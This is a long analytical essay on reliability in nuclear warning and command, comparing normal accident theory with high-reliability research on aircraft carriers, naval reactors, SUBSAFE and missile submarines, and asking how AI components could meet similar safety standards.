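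If good records were kept, a near-miss involving an AI system could teach investigators more than one involving a person. Engineers could save the sensor data, the model version and its settings, then replay the event thousands of times. They could remove one radar track or change the time of day and see whether the false warning disappeared. In contrast, investigators had to rely on Petrov's memory to learn why he doubted the 1983 warning, and they could not test whether four missiles or fifty would have changed his mind.

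Replay is also limited because it can show that a model makes a mistake under certain conditions, but not why. Recording only the model would miss faults elsewhere in the chain. In June 1980 the main computer analysed the sensor data correctly, and the error arose later, in the device that prepared the messages. Kroll and colleagues warn that AI developers often make a similar mistake by treating a model's test scores as evidence that the whole system is safe.

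Developers may also replace a model before anyone has fully understood its faults. NORAD's computer system had the opposite problem, since planners conceived it in 1968 and it came into use only in 1979. Officers who have learned that one model confuses decoys with warheads may find that its successor makes different mistakes. Engineers can preserve part of the lesson by testing new models on every past false alarm. But if developers also train their models on those cases, a perfect score will show only that a model can handle the old alarms.

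Suppliers may hold much of the evidence, including the training data and the records of earlier faults. After an accident, a company could blame the way officers used its software, while the military blamed the software itself. A government could reduce this problem by making access to the records a condition of the contract. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, also says that the people who build advanced AI generally do not understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators do not understand advanced AI.

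Classification would make cooperation harder, because a company's engineers may not be allowed to see the data that caused an error. It also hides cases from outside researchers. The public knows about the chatbot's error about the Chinese ship in 2026 only because unnamed sources told CNN.

AI may also make people more likely to treat a near-miss as proof of safety. If an officer catches a model's error, managers can report that human oversight worked without counting the errors that officers missed or that came to light only by luck.

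### The analyst's note about Minab

Documenting a lesson helps only if it reaches the people who need it. The February 2026 strike on the school in Minab, Iran, may be an example of this failure. According to a Los Angeles Times report on the investigation, summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the United States had classified the building as an Iranian naval facility. In 2019 an analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool reportedly had no link to the official database the military uses to develop targets. Staff later reviewed the building several times without updating the database.

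The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and government auditors had pointed out long-standing problems in 2020. It is unclear whether commanders used an optional procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target. Shanahan told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

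The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude model, used within Palantir's Maven software, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. The account does not show that AI chose the school or caused the mistake. The reported failures are an old database, a missing connection and human reviews that did not correct the record. A commander without AI could have relied on the same wrong entry.

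AI might have helped prevent the error. Some targeting specialists suggest software that compares the database with public maps and flags any contradictions for a person to review. The military would still have to connect its records and make someone responsible for resolving contradictions. Otherwise the software's alert could go unread, as the analyst's note reportedly did. Faster target selection would also leave less time to find old mistakes in the data.

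### Reviews, investigators and confidential reports

The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed state to carry out fail-safe reviews that take account of AI. Such reviews regularly and independently examine how to prevent the accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The Initiative argues that AI may undermine assumptions behind earlier reviews, for example that engineers can test a technology adequately and that it will behave largely as designed. A review could examine the whole warning and command chain, as well as the intelligence tools outside it, and find problems before they cause an alarm.

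The history of 427M shows that finding problems does not ensure they get fixed. The GAO had published three reports on NORAD's systems before its 1981 investigation, and several of its recommendations were still waiting for action. A fail-safe review would have more effect if the government had to answer each finding by a fixed date. Reviews every few years would be too infrequent for software that changes every few months, so a major change of model should trigger a new review.

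Independent investigators could examine the incidents that reviews fail to prevent. Hartinger compared NORAD's 1979 review board to an aircraft accident board, but NORAD's board belonged to the command it was examining. Outside investigators would have less reason to protect that command. They would need security clearances, access to the suppliers' records and the power to preserve a model before anyone updated it. But outsiders can also be reassured too easily. Hart and Goldwater criticised the management of the warning system but concluded that in June 1980 "the total system worked properly", because people had prevented any irreversible action.

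Many near-misses go unreported because the people involved fear punishment. American civil aviation addresses this with a confidential reporting programme run by NASA, which does not regulate pilots. NASA removes identifying details before it shares the reports, and the regulator usually waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. A nuclear version could collect cases in which an officer almost accepted a wrong AI assessment, or rejected a correct one.

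Such a programme would be harder to run for nuclear warning than for aviation. Airlines fly so often that analysts can find patterns in minor mistakes, whereas NORAD estimated only two or three computer false alarms a year. Software could supply more cases by recording every disagreement between an officer and a model. Reports would also be hard to keep anonymous, because colleagues can easily work out who was on duty on a particular night. Officers would need a firm promise that they would not be punished for reporting an honest mistake.

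## What high-reliability theorists reply

Sailors on American aircraft carriers already had such a promise in the 1980s. Anyone on the flight deck, down to the lowest rank, had a duty to halt flight operations if they saw certain dangers, without asking a superior first. Officers might criticise the decision later, but they did not punish a sailor for being wrong and often publicly congratulated one who was right. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, thought practices like this helped explain why carriers worked as well as they did.

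### The Berkeley research

Todd La Porte, a political scientist and former Marine attack pilot, began this research at the University of California, Berkeley, in the mid-1980s. His colleagues were Gene Rochlin, a physicist by training, and Karlene Roberts, a specialist in organisational behaviour. Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that Karl Weick, then at the University of Texas, soon joined them. La Porte knew Perrow's argument well because both men had worked with the presidential commission on Three Mile Island.

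The group wanted to know why some hazardous organisations had fewer serious accidents than Perrow's theory seemed to predict. It studied the federal air traffic control system, the electricity operations of the Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric, and two nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, the *Enterprise* and the *Carl Vinson*. It later added the Diablo Canyon nuclear power plant. Bourrier (2011) explains in *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organizations Project* that the researchers deliberately chose organisations that already seemed to perform exceptionally well. Their work can therefore show how successful organisations operate, but not how often organisations with the same habits fail.

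Bourrier's *The legacy of the theory of high reliability organizations* (2011) reports that a team of three went to sea on the carriers for five to ten days at a time over three years. One might work on deck while another watched the bridge and the third learned how to launch and recover aircraft. The paper also describes how Paul Schulman, another member of the group, later studied the control of California's electricity grid with Emery Roe.

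### How the carriers avoided accidents

An aircraft carrier seemed badly suited to safe operation. Half its officers left each year, and almost the whole crew changed every 40 months. Nobody on board knew every task needed to fly the aircraft safely, and little of that knowledge was written down.

Part of the explanation was that, although the ship had a steep formal hierarchy, the people closest to a problem made many of the decisions during flight operations. Officers from different units planned the next day's flying largely by arguing with each other, and appealed to a superior only when they could not agree.

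The crew also provided redundancy by checking each other's work. When an aircraft lands on a carrier, its hook catches a cable connected to machinery that slows it down. Four separate teams had to set this machinery by hand for the aircraft's weight and speed, and as many as a dozen people elsewhere on the ship might be listening to the settings over the radio. Experienced listeners reacted almost instantly to anything unexpected, many of them because they knew one another's jobs.

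By April 1987 the *Enterprise* had made 250,000 such landings, which required about a million settings, with no recorded loss of an aircraft to a setting error. Experienced crew members estimated that the whole US fleet had made six or seven serious setting errors in 20 years. But the Navy did not document errors that someone corrected in time, so nobody could count the near-misses.

Training never stopped, and most people on board were teaching one job while learning another. Rochlin and colleagues thought this kept the crew from becoming complacent. When the Navy cut one ship's preparation by two weeks to save money, the crew had to finish training during a difficult exercise, which visibly increased the risks to people and equipment.

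Outside pressure supports these habits. Bourrier writes that the group's original definition required society to demand operation without failure. Public fear of an accident gives regulators a reason to watch closely and governments a reason to pay for spare staff and training.

Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld later condensed the research into five principles, which Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, summarises:

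- Preoccupation with failure. Staff report and study every mistake, and treat a long period without failures as a sign that they may not be looking hard enough.
- Reluctance to simplify. People with different backgrounds offer competing explanations of an odd event.
- Sensitivity to operations. A small group always keeps a detailed picture of what the system is doing.
- Commitment to resilience. Teams practise improvising together when something surprising happens.
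- Under-specification of structures. Decisions go to whoever has the relevant expertise, and anyone can stop operations. Later versions call this deference to expertise.

### The 1994 exchange

Sagan's 1993 book turned the Berkeley research into one side of a debate. He called it the optimistic theory and Perrow's the pessimistic one. Borrie's *A Limit to Safety* quotes Sagan as writing that supporters of the optimistic theory believed "extremely safe operations are possible, even with extremely hazardous technologies", given the right organisation and management. As an example of the competing goals that Sagan found in nuclear commands, Borrie adds that in the 1970s the Air Force resisted adding safety devices to its warheads because it wanted to spend the money on new weapons.

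La Porte replied in a 1994 article, *A Strawman Speaks Up*. According to Bourrier, he denied that the two theories competed and presented his group's work as a continuation of Perrow's. On this view, the Berkeley researchers had described a rare achievement without promising that other organisations could repeat it.

Their earlier writing mostly supports him. The 1987 carrier article accepts that the idea of normal accidents "appears to be as well grounded in experience as in theory". Rochlin regretted the label "high-reliability organisation" because it implied an absolute standard, and suggested "reliability-seeking" instead. In a passage that Williams and Yampolskiy quote, La Porte even recommended Perrow's kind of analysis as a way to correct decision-makers who have unrealistic ideas about the systems they direct.

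Sagan's reading was still understandable. The carrier article identifies causes of good performance and warns the Navy against cutting time at sea, so it does give advice. Others later turned the research into instructions for becoming reliable, and companies and hospitals now aspire to be called high-reliability organizations.

Perrow denied that high-reliability theory was an offshoot of his own. He also suspected that its researchers had grown too close to the people they studied to judge them objectively. Rochlin and colleagues published their carrier article in the *Naval War College Review* and called the Navy their "gracious host". But they also reported that the Navy was reluctant to admit when a ship was not ready, and that an overambitious exercise might have contributed to the *Enterprise* running aground. Perrow and Sagan relied heavily on documents written after something had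 gone wrong, which make failure look more typical than it is, just as visits to successful ships make success look more typical.

In *Complexity, Tight–Coupling and Reliability*, Rijpma (1997) tried to combine the theories by asking how the strategies that make organisations reliable interact with complexity and tight coupling. He found that the theories sometimes conflict but sometimes reach similar conclusions about the same case, so each could borrow from the other. On an aircraft carrier, for example, the many people listening to the radio add connections between units, which Perrow would count as complexity, but they also make the state of the system more visible, which reduces complexity in his sense.

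Rijpma returned to the subject in 2003 with *From Deadlock to Dead End*, a title that suggests he had become less hopeful. Haavik (2021) observes in *Debates and politics in safety science* that the main arguments have changed very little. Some critics doubt that the theories' basic assumptions differ clearly, and Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) criticize both theories for confusing reliability with safety.

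### Where the theories really disagree

Some of the conflict disappears once the time period is specified. Suppose a system has a one in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe each year. Over 1,000 years, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 63 per cent, and it approaches certainty over longer periods, as Perrow would expect. Over 50 years it is only about 5 per cent, so a researcher who followed the system for a whole career would probably never see a catastrophe.

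Shrivastava and colleagues, as summarised by Williams and Yampolskiy, similarly argue that an accident that is inevitable in the long run may not matter if the system will close long before the accident is likely to happen. This argument is reasonable for a chemical plant with a planned life of 40 years. But nuclear-armed states have set no closing date for their warning systems, and a 5 per cent chance of nuclear war would be very large.

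Shrivastava and colleagues also use the idea of practical drift, the slow separation of everyday habits from written procedures. High-reliability theory describes an organisation well while it keeps to its careful routines. In quiet years, however, people find shortcuts, and the parts of the system gradually become less closely coordinated. The shortcuts do little harm until an emergency requires everyone to act together, and then Perrow's theory describes the organisation better. Nuclear warning is especially vulnerable to this drift because its staff may spend decades in peacetime and then have minutes to judge an attack.

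Disagreement remains over whether a good organisation can keep its habits indefinitely. An American patient safety foundation's newsletter (APSF 2003) describes how such habits collapsed within hours aboard the submarine *Greeneville*, which struck and sank a Japanese fishing training ship in 2001. A sonar operator and a technician did not question their commanding officer's actions, although their jobs required them to. The newsletter concludes that the submarine had changed from a high-reliability organisation into a low-reliability one.

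If an organisation loses the "high-reliability" label whenever it has a serious accident, no accident can count against high-reliability theory. A fair test would assess the organisation's habits first and then check whether they predicted its later accident record.

The same problem affects the dispute over nuclear weapons. Borrie thinks nuclear weapons organisations are far from highly reliable. La Porte could accept this without giving up his findings, because his group had not studied those organisations. But Sagan's evidence would still count against anyone who cited the aircraft carriers as evidence that nuclear command is safe.

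The carriers are also a poor model for nuclear warning because their crews get much more real practice. One deployment involved 8,000 to 10,000 landings, and a mistake usually endangered only one aircraft. Warning crews can rehearse for a large attack but have never experienced one. High-reliability theory may therefore apply better to their daily work, such as maintaining sensors and dismissing false tracks, than to decisions about how to respond to an attack.

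### From crews to AI

Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, applied the five principles to AI in 2018. He wanted people and software to form a high-reliability organisation together. The software would monitor for anomalies and near-misses, combine several different models and send problems to the person best able to handle them.

Dietterich also argued that nobody should use AI where the surrounding organisation cannot become highly reliable. His example was face recognition by the police in South Wales, which helped find 234 people wanted for arrest over 15 public events but also produced 2,451 false alarms, so about 91 per cent of its alerts were wrong. He thought a police force could manage this by having staff check every alert and look for patterns in the errors. An officer with the same software in a body camera, facing someone who might be armed, would have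 no chance to do so.

Finally, Dietterich wanted AI to monitor the organisation itself for signs of overconfidence or inattention, with the power to halt operations. Such a monitor might have helped aboard the *Greeneville*. In nuclear command, it would create another always/never problem, because software that could stop a mistaken launch could also stop an authorised one.

The experiments of 2025 and 2026 on shared errors suggest that using several models, as Dietterich advised, may offer less protection than he hoped, unless engineers measure how often the models fail together.

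More recently, Chris Ansell, director of Berkeley's Center for Catastrophic Risk Management, took up the subject in *The AI Two-Step*, an essay that cites research from 2026. He considers AI as likely to improve safety as to create new risks, but offers no measurements to support this. He proposes examining first how the technology itself fails, then how it interacts with the organisation around it. As an example, he cites Carl Macrae's study of a fatal Uber self-driving car crash, which found weak supervision and gaps in safety expertise as well as technical faults.

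Ansell mainly asks whether AI extends people's abilities or replaces them. He borrows a distinction between "enabling" organisations, where employees can understand and adjust their equipment, and "coercive" ones, where only specialists can repair it. Warning software would be enabling if an officer could see that one sensor was faulty and remove it from the calculation without waiting for a contractor.

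### Can a learned component meet the same standards?

Neither Dietterich nor Ansell discusses nuclear warning, so applying their ideas to it requires inference. The carrier research suggests judging a learned component partly by what it lets the crew do.

Sailors could raise doubts partly because a mistaken alarm did not hurt their careers. Developers can likewise let a model answer "unknown" or refer a case to an officer. But if they penalise it in training for every needless referral, it will refer fewer cases overall and miss some that officers needed to see. If they set the penalty too low, officers may receive so many referrals that they stop paying attention. The right penalty depends on both the model and how many cases the staff can examine.

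A referral should also be simple. Williams and Yampolskiy point out that software that reports only that something has gone wrong is easier to fix than software that gives a misleading reason. They describe a simulated household robot that explained its failures in words, with about 90 per cent accuracy, and helped inexperienced users correct them. That could be very useful in a home, but in a warning centre the one wrong explanation in ten might send officers to the wrong sensor when they had no time for a second attempt.

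Questioning a model is harder than questioning a colleague. Williams and Yampolskiy compare AI explanations with experiments on people whose brain hemispheres had been surgically disconnected. When the nonspeaking hemisphere caused an action, the speaking hemisphere didn't know the reason and confidently invented one. A language model might similarly give an officer a plausible explanation that had little to do with how it classified the signal. Officers could learn more by changing the input and seeing whether the answer changed, as investigators could when replaying a false alarm.

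AI could record near-errors better than aircraft carrier crews do, because software can save every case in which it almost gave a different answer. Someone would still have to study those cases, and the record would miss errors that the model made with high confidence.

Human redundancy, in which several people can catch the same error, depends on how managers use the time AI saves. A dozen people on an aircraft carrier could catch a wrong setting because they knew each other's work. If software took over most of the routine checking, the remaining staff might lose that familiarity, even if the rules still required them to supervise the software. Managers could preserve the familiarity by having officers regularly do the work without the software, but this would use some of the time saved.

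Outside scrutiny is also difficult because the public cannot see most false nuclear warnings, whereas people know when an aircraft has crashed. Independent investigators could supply some of the missing public pressure, but only if they published at least a general account of their findings.

Carrier crews changed constantly, but never all at once. Experienced petty officers moved between similar ships and taught newcomers, so knowledge survived the turnover. A model update can replace all the learned criteria overnight. The Navy of the 1980s was more cautious about changing equipment. Crews still recorded radar data with grease pencils and generally changed a proven method only after some unit had demonstrated an improvement at sea.

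Warning centres could follow that example by keeping one version of a model for a long period and running its successor alongside it before switching. Officers could then learn how the new version fails while still relying on the old one. If the new version corrected a dangerous fault, the delay would leave that fault in place for longer, so centres would also need a way to make urgent repairs and tell officers that the model had changed.

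## Naval reactors and missile submarines as counterexamples

The aircraft carriers that the Berkeley group studied were nuclear-powered, and their reactors are harder to reconcile with Perrow's theory than their flight decks. Perrow classified nuclear power plants as both interactively complex and tightly coupled, the combination he expected to produce system accidents. The US Navy has run reactors of the same basic type as the one at Three Mile Island on warships since 1955 and has never reported a reactor accident.

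### What the record counts

The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (2025), usually called Naval Reactors, is a joint office of the Navy and the Department of Energy. Most of the figures below come from the office itself. The latest mileage comes from the American Nuclear Society's *Access anywhere, anytime* (2026), and the total number of reactors from The Canadian Record's *Texas Panhandle Native Retires as Navy Master Chief*.

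| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 97 reactors operating in December 2024 | Reactors in warships, and apparently some used for training and testing |
| More than 7,600 reactor-years by December 2024 | One reactor in service for one year is one reactor-year |
| Over 177 million miles by December 2024, and over 179 million by April 2026 | Distance travelled by ships and submarines under nuclear power |
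| 273 reactors since the programme began | All the reactors it has operated, including retired ones |

At the end of 2024 the Navy's 11 nuclear-powered carriers had two reactors each and its 66 submarines had one each, for a total of 88. The other nine were probably in training ships and test plants on land. NASA (2003) included both in an earlier count when it compared its own safety practices with the Navy's.

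NASA put the Navy's total at 5,400 reactor-years in mid-2003. The total has since grown by about 100 a year, roughly the number of reactors in the programme, so it seems to include time when reactors are shut down in port. Mileage is an even weaker measure of safety. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the space shuttles had covered about 420 million miles, more than three times the Navy's total at the time, and NASA had lost two of them with their crews.

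Sources also describe the Navy's reactor record differently. The Columbia board wrote that the Navy had never had a reactor accident, while WTOP's *America 250* (2026) claims only that no reactor accident has cost a life at sea. Neither claim covers the two nuclear submarines that sank in the 1960s.

If every reactor-year carries the same risk, 7,600 reactor-years without an accident give 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below about one accident in 2,500 reactor-years. At that upper limit, 97 reactors would have an accident about every 26 years on average. If the true rate were one in 5,000, the Navy would have had about a 22 per cent chance of reaching this point without an accident. The record is excellent, but it does not rule out Perrow's claim that an accident will happen eventually.

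### How Rickover's system works

Hyman Rickover, then a Navy captain, took charge of the programme in 1948 and ran it for more than 33 years. He made one office responsible for each reactor from design to disposal. The director still serves for eight years, the longest fixed term in the US military. Rickover believed that only an individual can be responsible for something, so it should always be possible to name the person responsible for a failure.

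The director also helps to choose the operators. Houston (2026) told the Senate in *Statement of Admiral William Houston* that he personally interviews hundreds of officer candidates, as Rickover did. Recruits spend 24 weeks in the classroom and another 24 training on a working reactor. They must qualify again when they join a ship, and officers later take a further examination set by headquarters.

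Rickover wanted operators to understand both what a procedure required and why it worked. The staff at Three Mile Island followed their training in a situation where doing so made things worse.

The reactors are small and relatively uncomplicated. According to the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program, they can respond to changes in operating conditions without immediate action by the crew. NASA found that the design rules emphasised giving operators time to respond to a fault and to back each other up. Different groups also had to analyse each design's safety separately.

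Crews follow written procedures, and any departure from normal operations needs formal, documented consideration. Engineers record the reasons for technical decisions in "Why?" documents. If nobody objects to a proposal, managers must look for objections themselves.

The director of the naval reactors program learns of small faults quickly. In 2003 the heads of field offices wrote to the director every two weeks. Captains wrote every three months while their ships were operating and every month during maintenance. They were expected to report matters that had not yet become problems. The main contractors earned a fixed fee with no bonuses, so they had less reason to hide a fault in order to finish early.

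Much of this matches Perrow's own advice to make systems simpler and slower. The Navy's engineers seem to have done this, which would make a naval reactor less complex and less tightly coupled on his chart than the one at Three Mile Island. If so, the Navy's record is good evidence that organisations can make dangerous technology safer, but weaker evidence that they can run a complex, tightly coupled system without accidents.

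The Navy also faced Perrow's conflict between central control and local discretion. Headquarters makes all the major technical decisions, but a submarine crew under the Arctic ice has to handle an emergency alone. Paul Bierly and J.-C. Spender examined this conflict in a 1995 article on nuclear submarines, the subject of Talking About Organizations' *Culture and High Reliability*. They argued that researchers had concentrated on formal structure and neglected culture, meaning the knowledge and habits that a crew shares. People who have gone through the same selection and training and constantly check each other's work can act on their own in ways their superiors would expect.

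This account plausibly explains how a strict hierarchy can leave room for judgement, but it rests on a single successful case. The Navy both simplified its reactors and shaped its culture, so Bierly and Spender's case cannot show how much each contributed to the safety record.

### The loss of the Thresher

On 10 April 1963 the submarine USS *Thresher* sank during a deep test dive off New England, killing all 129 people on board. Nobody knows the exact cause. Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, gave Congress the Navy's best reconstruction:

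1. At least one pipe joint failed, and sea water entered the engine room.
2. The crew could not reach the equipment they needed to stop the flooding.
3. Salt spray short-circuited electrical parts. The reactor shut down, and the submarine lost propulsion.
4. The crew tried to rise by blowing water out of the ballast tanks, but moisture in the air system froze and blocked the pipes.

If this is right, the *Thresher* had several of the features Perrow described. Water from a pipe reached electrical equipment because the two were close together, and the failures followed each other too quickly for the crew to recover. Some of the danger was foreseeable, however. During the submarine's last maintenance period, the shipyard tested only as many of about 3,000 similar joints as it could without delaying the ship. Of the 145 it tested, 14 per cent were substandard. At that rate, more than 400 joints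 on the submarine may have been substandard.

The loss does not count as a reactor accident, although the reactor's shutdown probably helped to sink the ship. A shutdown protects a reactor, but at that depth the crew needed the reactor's power to reach the surface.

### SUBSAFE

Within two months the Navy set up a submarine safety programme called SUBSAFE. Its only purpose is to keep water out of a submarine and to make sure the crew can surface if water gets in. Other programmes deal with fires, weapons and reactors.

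Inspectors certify a submarine's design, materials, construction and testing. Each job on a critical part must produce signed records, which the Navy calls objective quality evidence. If the records are missing, inspectors will not certify the work, even if it was done well. Anyone who later opens a certified system has to document the work and restore the system to its certified condition.

One office sets the technical requirements, another manages cost and schedule, and a third audits the work. A manager who is behind schedule therefore cannot waive a requirement alone.

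Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, about one every three years. From then until Sullivan spoke in 2003 it lost only one, the *Scorpion*, which had not been certified under SUBSAFE and sank in 1968 with 99 men on board. Rear Admiral J. Clarke Orzalli, who chaired SUBSAFE's oversight committee from 2010 to 2012, wrote that no certified submarine had been lost in the programme's first 50 years.

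At the earlier rate, the Navy would have lost about 13 submarines in those 40 years, so the improvement is much too large to be luck. SUBSAFE probably explains only part of it. The earlier rate covers a period starting with the primitive submarines of the First World War, and designs, navigation and rescue equipment all improved over the century.

The programme also declined for a time. Reviews in the mid-1980s found that past success had made people complacent and that they were starting to treat standards as goals instead of requirements. This is the practical drift that Shrivastava and colleagues described. But the Navy's own auditors found it before another submarine sank, as high-reliability theorists would hope. Since then the Navy has continued to use the *Thresher* in annual training, where staff listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing.

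### The comparison with NASA

In February 2003 the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its way back to Earth, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had damaged its wing during launch. Foam had struck shuttles for 22 years, and managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board used both high-reliability theory and normal accident theory, though it thought neither fitted the accident entirely. It considered high-reliability theory "extremely useful" for describing the culture NASA should have. It drew on normal accident theory for its warning that extra safety systems add complexity and can interact in unintended ways.

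The board then compared NASA with Naval Reactors and SUBSAFE. The Navy kept technical authority separate from responsibility for cost and schedule, whereas the shuttle programme controlled both its engineering and its safety checks. NASA also granted exceptions to its requirements more easily than the Navy did. The Navy had trained more than 5,000 people on the lessons of NASA's 1986 *Challenger* disaster, but NASA did not make similar use of the accident in training its new engineers.

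The board recommended the Navy's separation of powers as a model. NORAD's computer system had no similar separation in the 1970s, since the Air Force accepted the system in 1979 despite warnings about its computers. An independent technical office with the power to reject the system might have delayed its acceptance.

The comparison is limited because the Navy operates many similar reactors every day, while NASA flew a few experimental spacecraft a few times a year. The board also conceded that no organisation handling such technology can avoid accidents indefinitely, which is close to Perrow's position.

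### Tests of the counterexample

Soviet submarines used similar reactors, with much worse results. In July 1961 a coolant leak on the submarine K-19 left one of its reactors without cooling, and there was no backup system. Crew members improvised one by welding pipes in a highly radioactive compartment, and eight of them died within weeks. In August 1985 a chain reaction began in another submarine, K-431, as workers refuelled it near Vladivostok, and the resulting explosion killed ten people.

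These accidents suggest that the American record depended on more than the technology. They do not clearly support Perrow either, because engineers can foresee the danger of a missing backup or a mishandled reactor lid. The contrast mostly supports the view that design standards and organisation matter a great deal.

The American programme has also had failures in the areas it is most proud of. In 2014 the Navy found that sailors working as instructors at its reactor training site in Charleston, South Carolina, had been sharing answers to qualification exams. The cheating had gone on for at least seven years, and the Navy moved to expel at least 34 people. It therefore affected the system that was supposed to guarantee competence.

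A sailor who was offered the answers reported it, which is how the culture was meant to work, but many others had said nothing for years. There is no public evidence that the cheating endangered a reactor, but the case shows that an organisation can have a clean accident record while one of its main safeguards is failing.

Outsiders can check only part of this record. Most of the technical requirements are classified, and Naval Reactors both operates and regulates its reactors. Even NASA's description of the programme was signed by a Naval Reactors official who had helped verify it. A large release of radioactivity would be hard to hide, because the ships visit more than 150 ports in over 50 countries. Near-misses would be the best evidence of how wide the safety margin is, but they are much easier to keep secret.

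Finally, a reactor that engineers have designed to be forgiving is less tightly coupled than a warning chain built for launch on warning.

| | Naval reactor | Launch on warning |
|---|---|---|
| Safe response to doubt | Usually to shut down and keep cooling the core | To wait, which may mean losing the silo missiles |
| Time available | Designers can increase it | The missile's flight time limits it |
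| Practice | Crews run the real system every day | Nobody has experienced a large attack |
| Source of surprises | Faults, mistakes and battle damage | All of these, and an enemy trying to deceive the sensors |

The loss of the *Thresher* shows that shutting down a reactor is not always safe for the ship. Even so, a reactor crew can normally stop and think, while officers facing a launch warning may not be able to. The Navy's success with reactors is therefore weak evidence that equally good staff could run a launch-on-warning system safely.

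### Why a hidden submarine can wait

Missile submarines are a better comparison with nuclear command because they are part of it. The United States has 14, each able to carry 20 Trident missiles. Admiral Daryl Caudle, the Navy's most senior officer, described them to Congress as the "most survivable leg" of the nuclear forces, which also include silo missiles and bombers.

Missile submarines have slack because they are hard to find. Suppose a warning centre reports an attack and the president is unsure whether to believe it. If the warning is true, the country could lose its silo missiles and any submarines in port during an hour's delay, but a submarine on patrol could still fire afterwards. If the warning is false, the mistake will become clear within that hour, before anyone has launched anything.

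A submerged submarine has no sensors that could detect a distant missile launch, so the crew do not have to judge the warning. They check that an order is authentic and carry it out. Waiting therefore protects against a false warning only if the president uses the time. It does not help once a mistaken order has gone out with the correct codes.

A submarine may also survive longer than the people who command it. If leaders expect an attack to kill them or destroy their transmitters, they may feel pressure to send the order early, even though the missiles are safe. The US Navy keeps aircraft that can transmit to submarines if ground stations are destroyed. In Britain, each prime minister instead writes sealed instructions for the submarine commanders to open if the government no longer exists. Like the Soviet Perimeter system, these letters give leaders a reason to wait.

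Submarines can also shorten the warning time of the country they target, because they can fire from close to its coast. The submarines that allow American leaders to wait could therefore make Russian or Chinese leaders feel more rushed.

Hiding also creates dangers. In February 2009 the British submarine *Vanguard* and the French submarine *Le Triomphant*, both carrying nuclear missiles, collided in the Atlantic. They were moving slowly, nobody was hurt, and both governments said that nuclear safety had not been at risk. The French navy at first thought its submarine had hit a shipping container.

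Neither crew seems to have detected the other in time, probably because both submarines were so quiet, and the two allies kept their patrol areas secret even from each other. This secrecy made sense for each navy individually but made a collision possible. The collision was an unplanned interaction of the kind Perrow described, between two organisations with strong safety cultures. It did not lead to disaster, partly because neither crew had any reason to act quickly afterwards.

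### What the Navy's methods would require of AI

Naval Reactors changes its equipment slowly. Houston told the Senate that the Navy was completing more than two decades of work on the reactor plant for its next class of missile submarine. It had also recently refuelled two older submarines with reactor cores stored for several decades. Engineers could still use them because the design had not changed and people still understood it.

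An AI model may be out of date within a year. If three warning centres used the same model for a year before replacing it, they would gain three centre-years of experience. At that rate, they would need more than 2,500 years to match the Navy's 7,600 reactor-years, and each new model would make some of the earlier experience less relevant.

Several of Rickover's rules would also be hard to apply to a learned model. Engineers could write a "Why?" document explaining their choice of training data, but not one for each criterion the model had learned. It would be hard to name one person responsible for a model that a company had trained, a contractor had adapted and the Air Force had connected to its sensors. For these reasons, a strict follower of Rickover might keep learned components out of warning systems altogether.

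But Rickover was open to new technology. Nobody had built a reactor for a ship before, and he took a nuclear submarine to sea less than seven years after his office opened. He tried two reactor designs, and the Navy abandoned liquid-metal cooling after using it on the submarine *Seawolf*. SUBSAFE later accepted computerised steering controls. The Navy was cautious mostly in how much evidence it required before trusting a technology. The 2003 comparison with NASA gives little information about how the Navy applied that standard to software, because the two organisations left software for later discussions.

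SUBSAFE's records could be adapted to AI fairly easily. A warning centre could refuse to use any model without signed evidence of its training data, the tests it passed and who approved it. An update would count as opening a certified system, and the model would lose its certification until engineers retested it.

Deciding which software needs certification would be harder. SUBSAFE covers the parts that keep a submarine watertight or bring it back to the surface, and engineers can mark them on a drawing. Information has no such physical boundary. The chatbot's report about the Chinese ship, for example, came from outside the nuclear chain, so certifying only the sensors would miss this kind of error. Including every such source would extend certification to much of military intelligence.

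*Innovation and Learning in High-Reliability Organizations* (Bierly, Gallagher and Spender, 2008) describes how the Navy used a common platform for its attack submarines and changed them in modules, which let it introduce some changes without disturbing everything else. A warning centre could similarly replace a model while keeping its output format fixed. But the new model could make different mistakes, so engineers would have to retest the whole chain, not only the module.

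People inside the Navy recognise that their methods work best with technology they know. In remarks published by the Naval Submarine League, a speaker from the office that runs the submarines' missiles said that the office did well "with the familiar" and found new endeavours more challenging. AI that predicts when a pump will fail would suit those methods better than AI that judges whether an attack has begun. Pumps fail often enough for engineers to check the predictions, and a wrong prediction usually leads only to an unnecessary repair or a switch to the spare.

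## Other explanations of accidents with military software

Rickover's office controlled each naval reactor from design to disposal, whereas contractors write most of the US military's software, and its future operators often have little say until late in the process. In *Machine Failing*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that normal accident theory and high-reliability theory both start too late, because they concentrate on software already in service, after officials and contractors have made most of the decisions that affect safety. He cites a study of military aviation mishaps that traced 70 to 90 per cent of such decisions to the stage when engineers develop the basic concept.

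### Decisions made before anyone uses the software

The Pentagon has traditionally developed software by the waterfall method. Officials write down the requirements, contractors design and build the program, and operators test it near the end. Ding thinks this leads to displays that are hard to use under stress and to dangers that an experienced operator would have noticed. When operators do find a fault, fixing it may by then cost too much or take too long.

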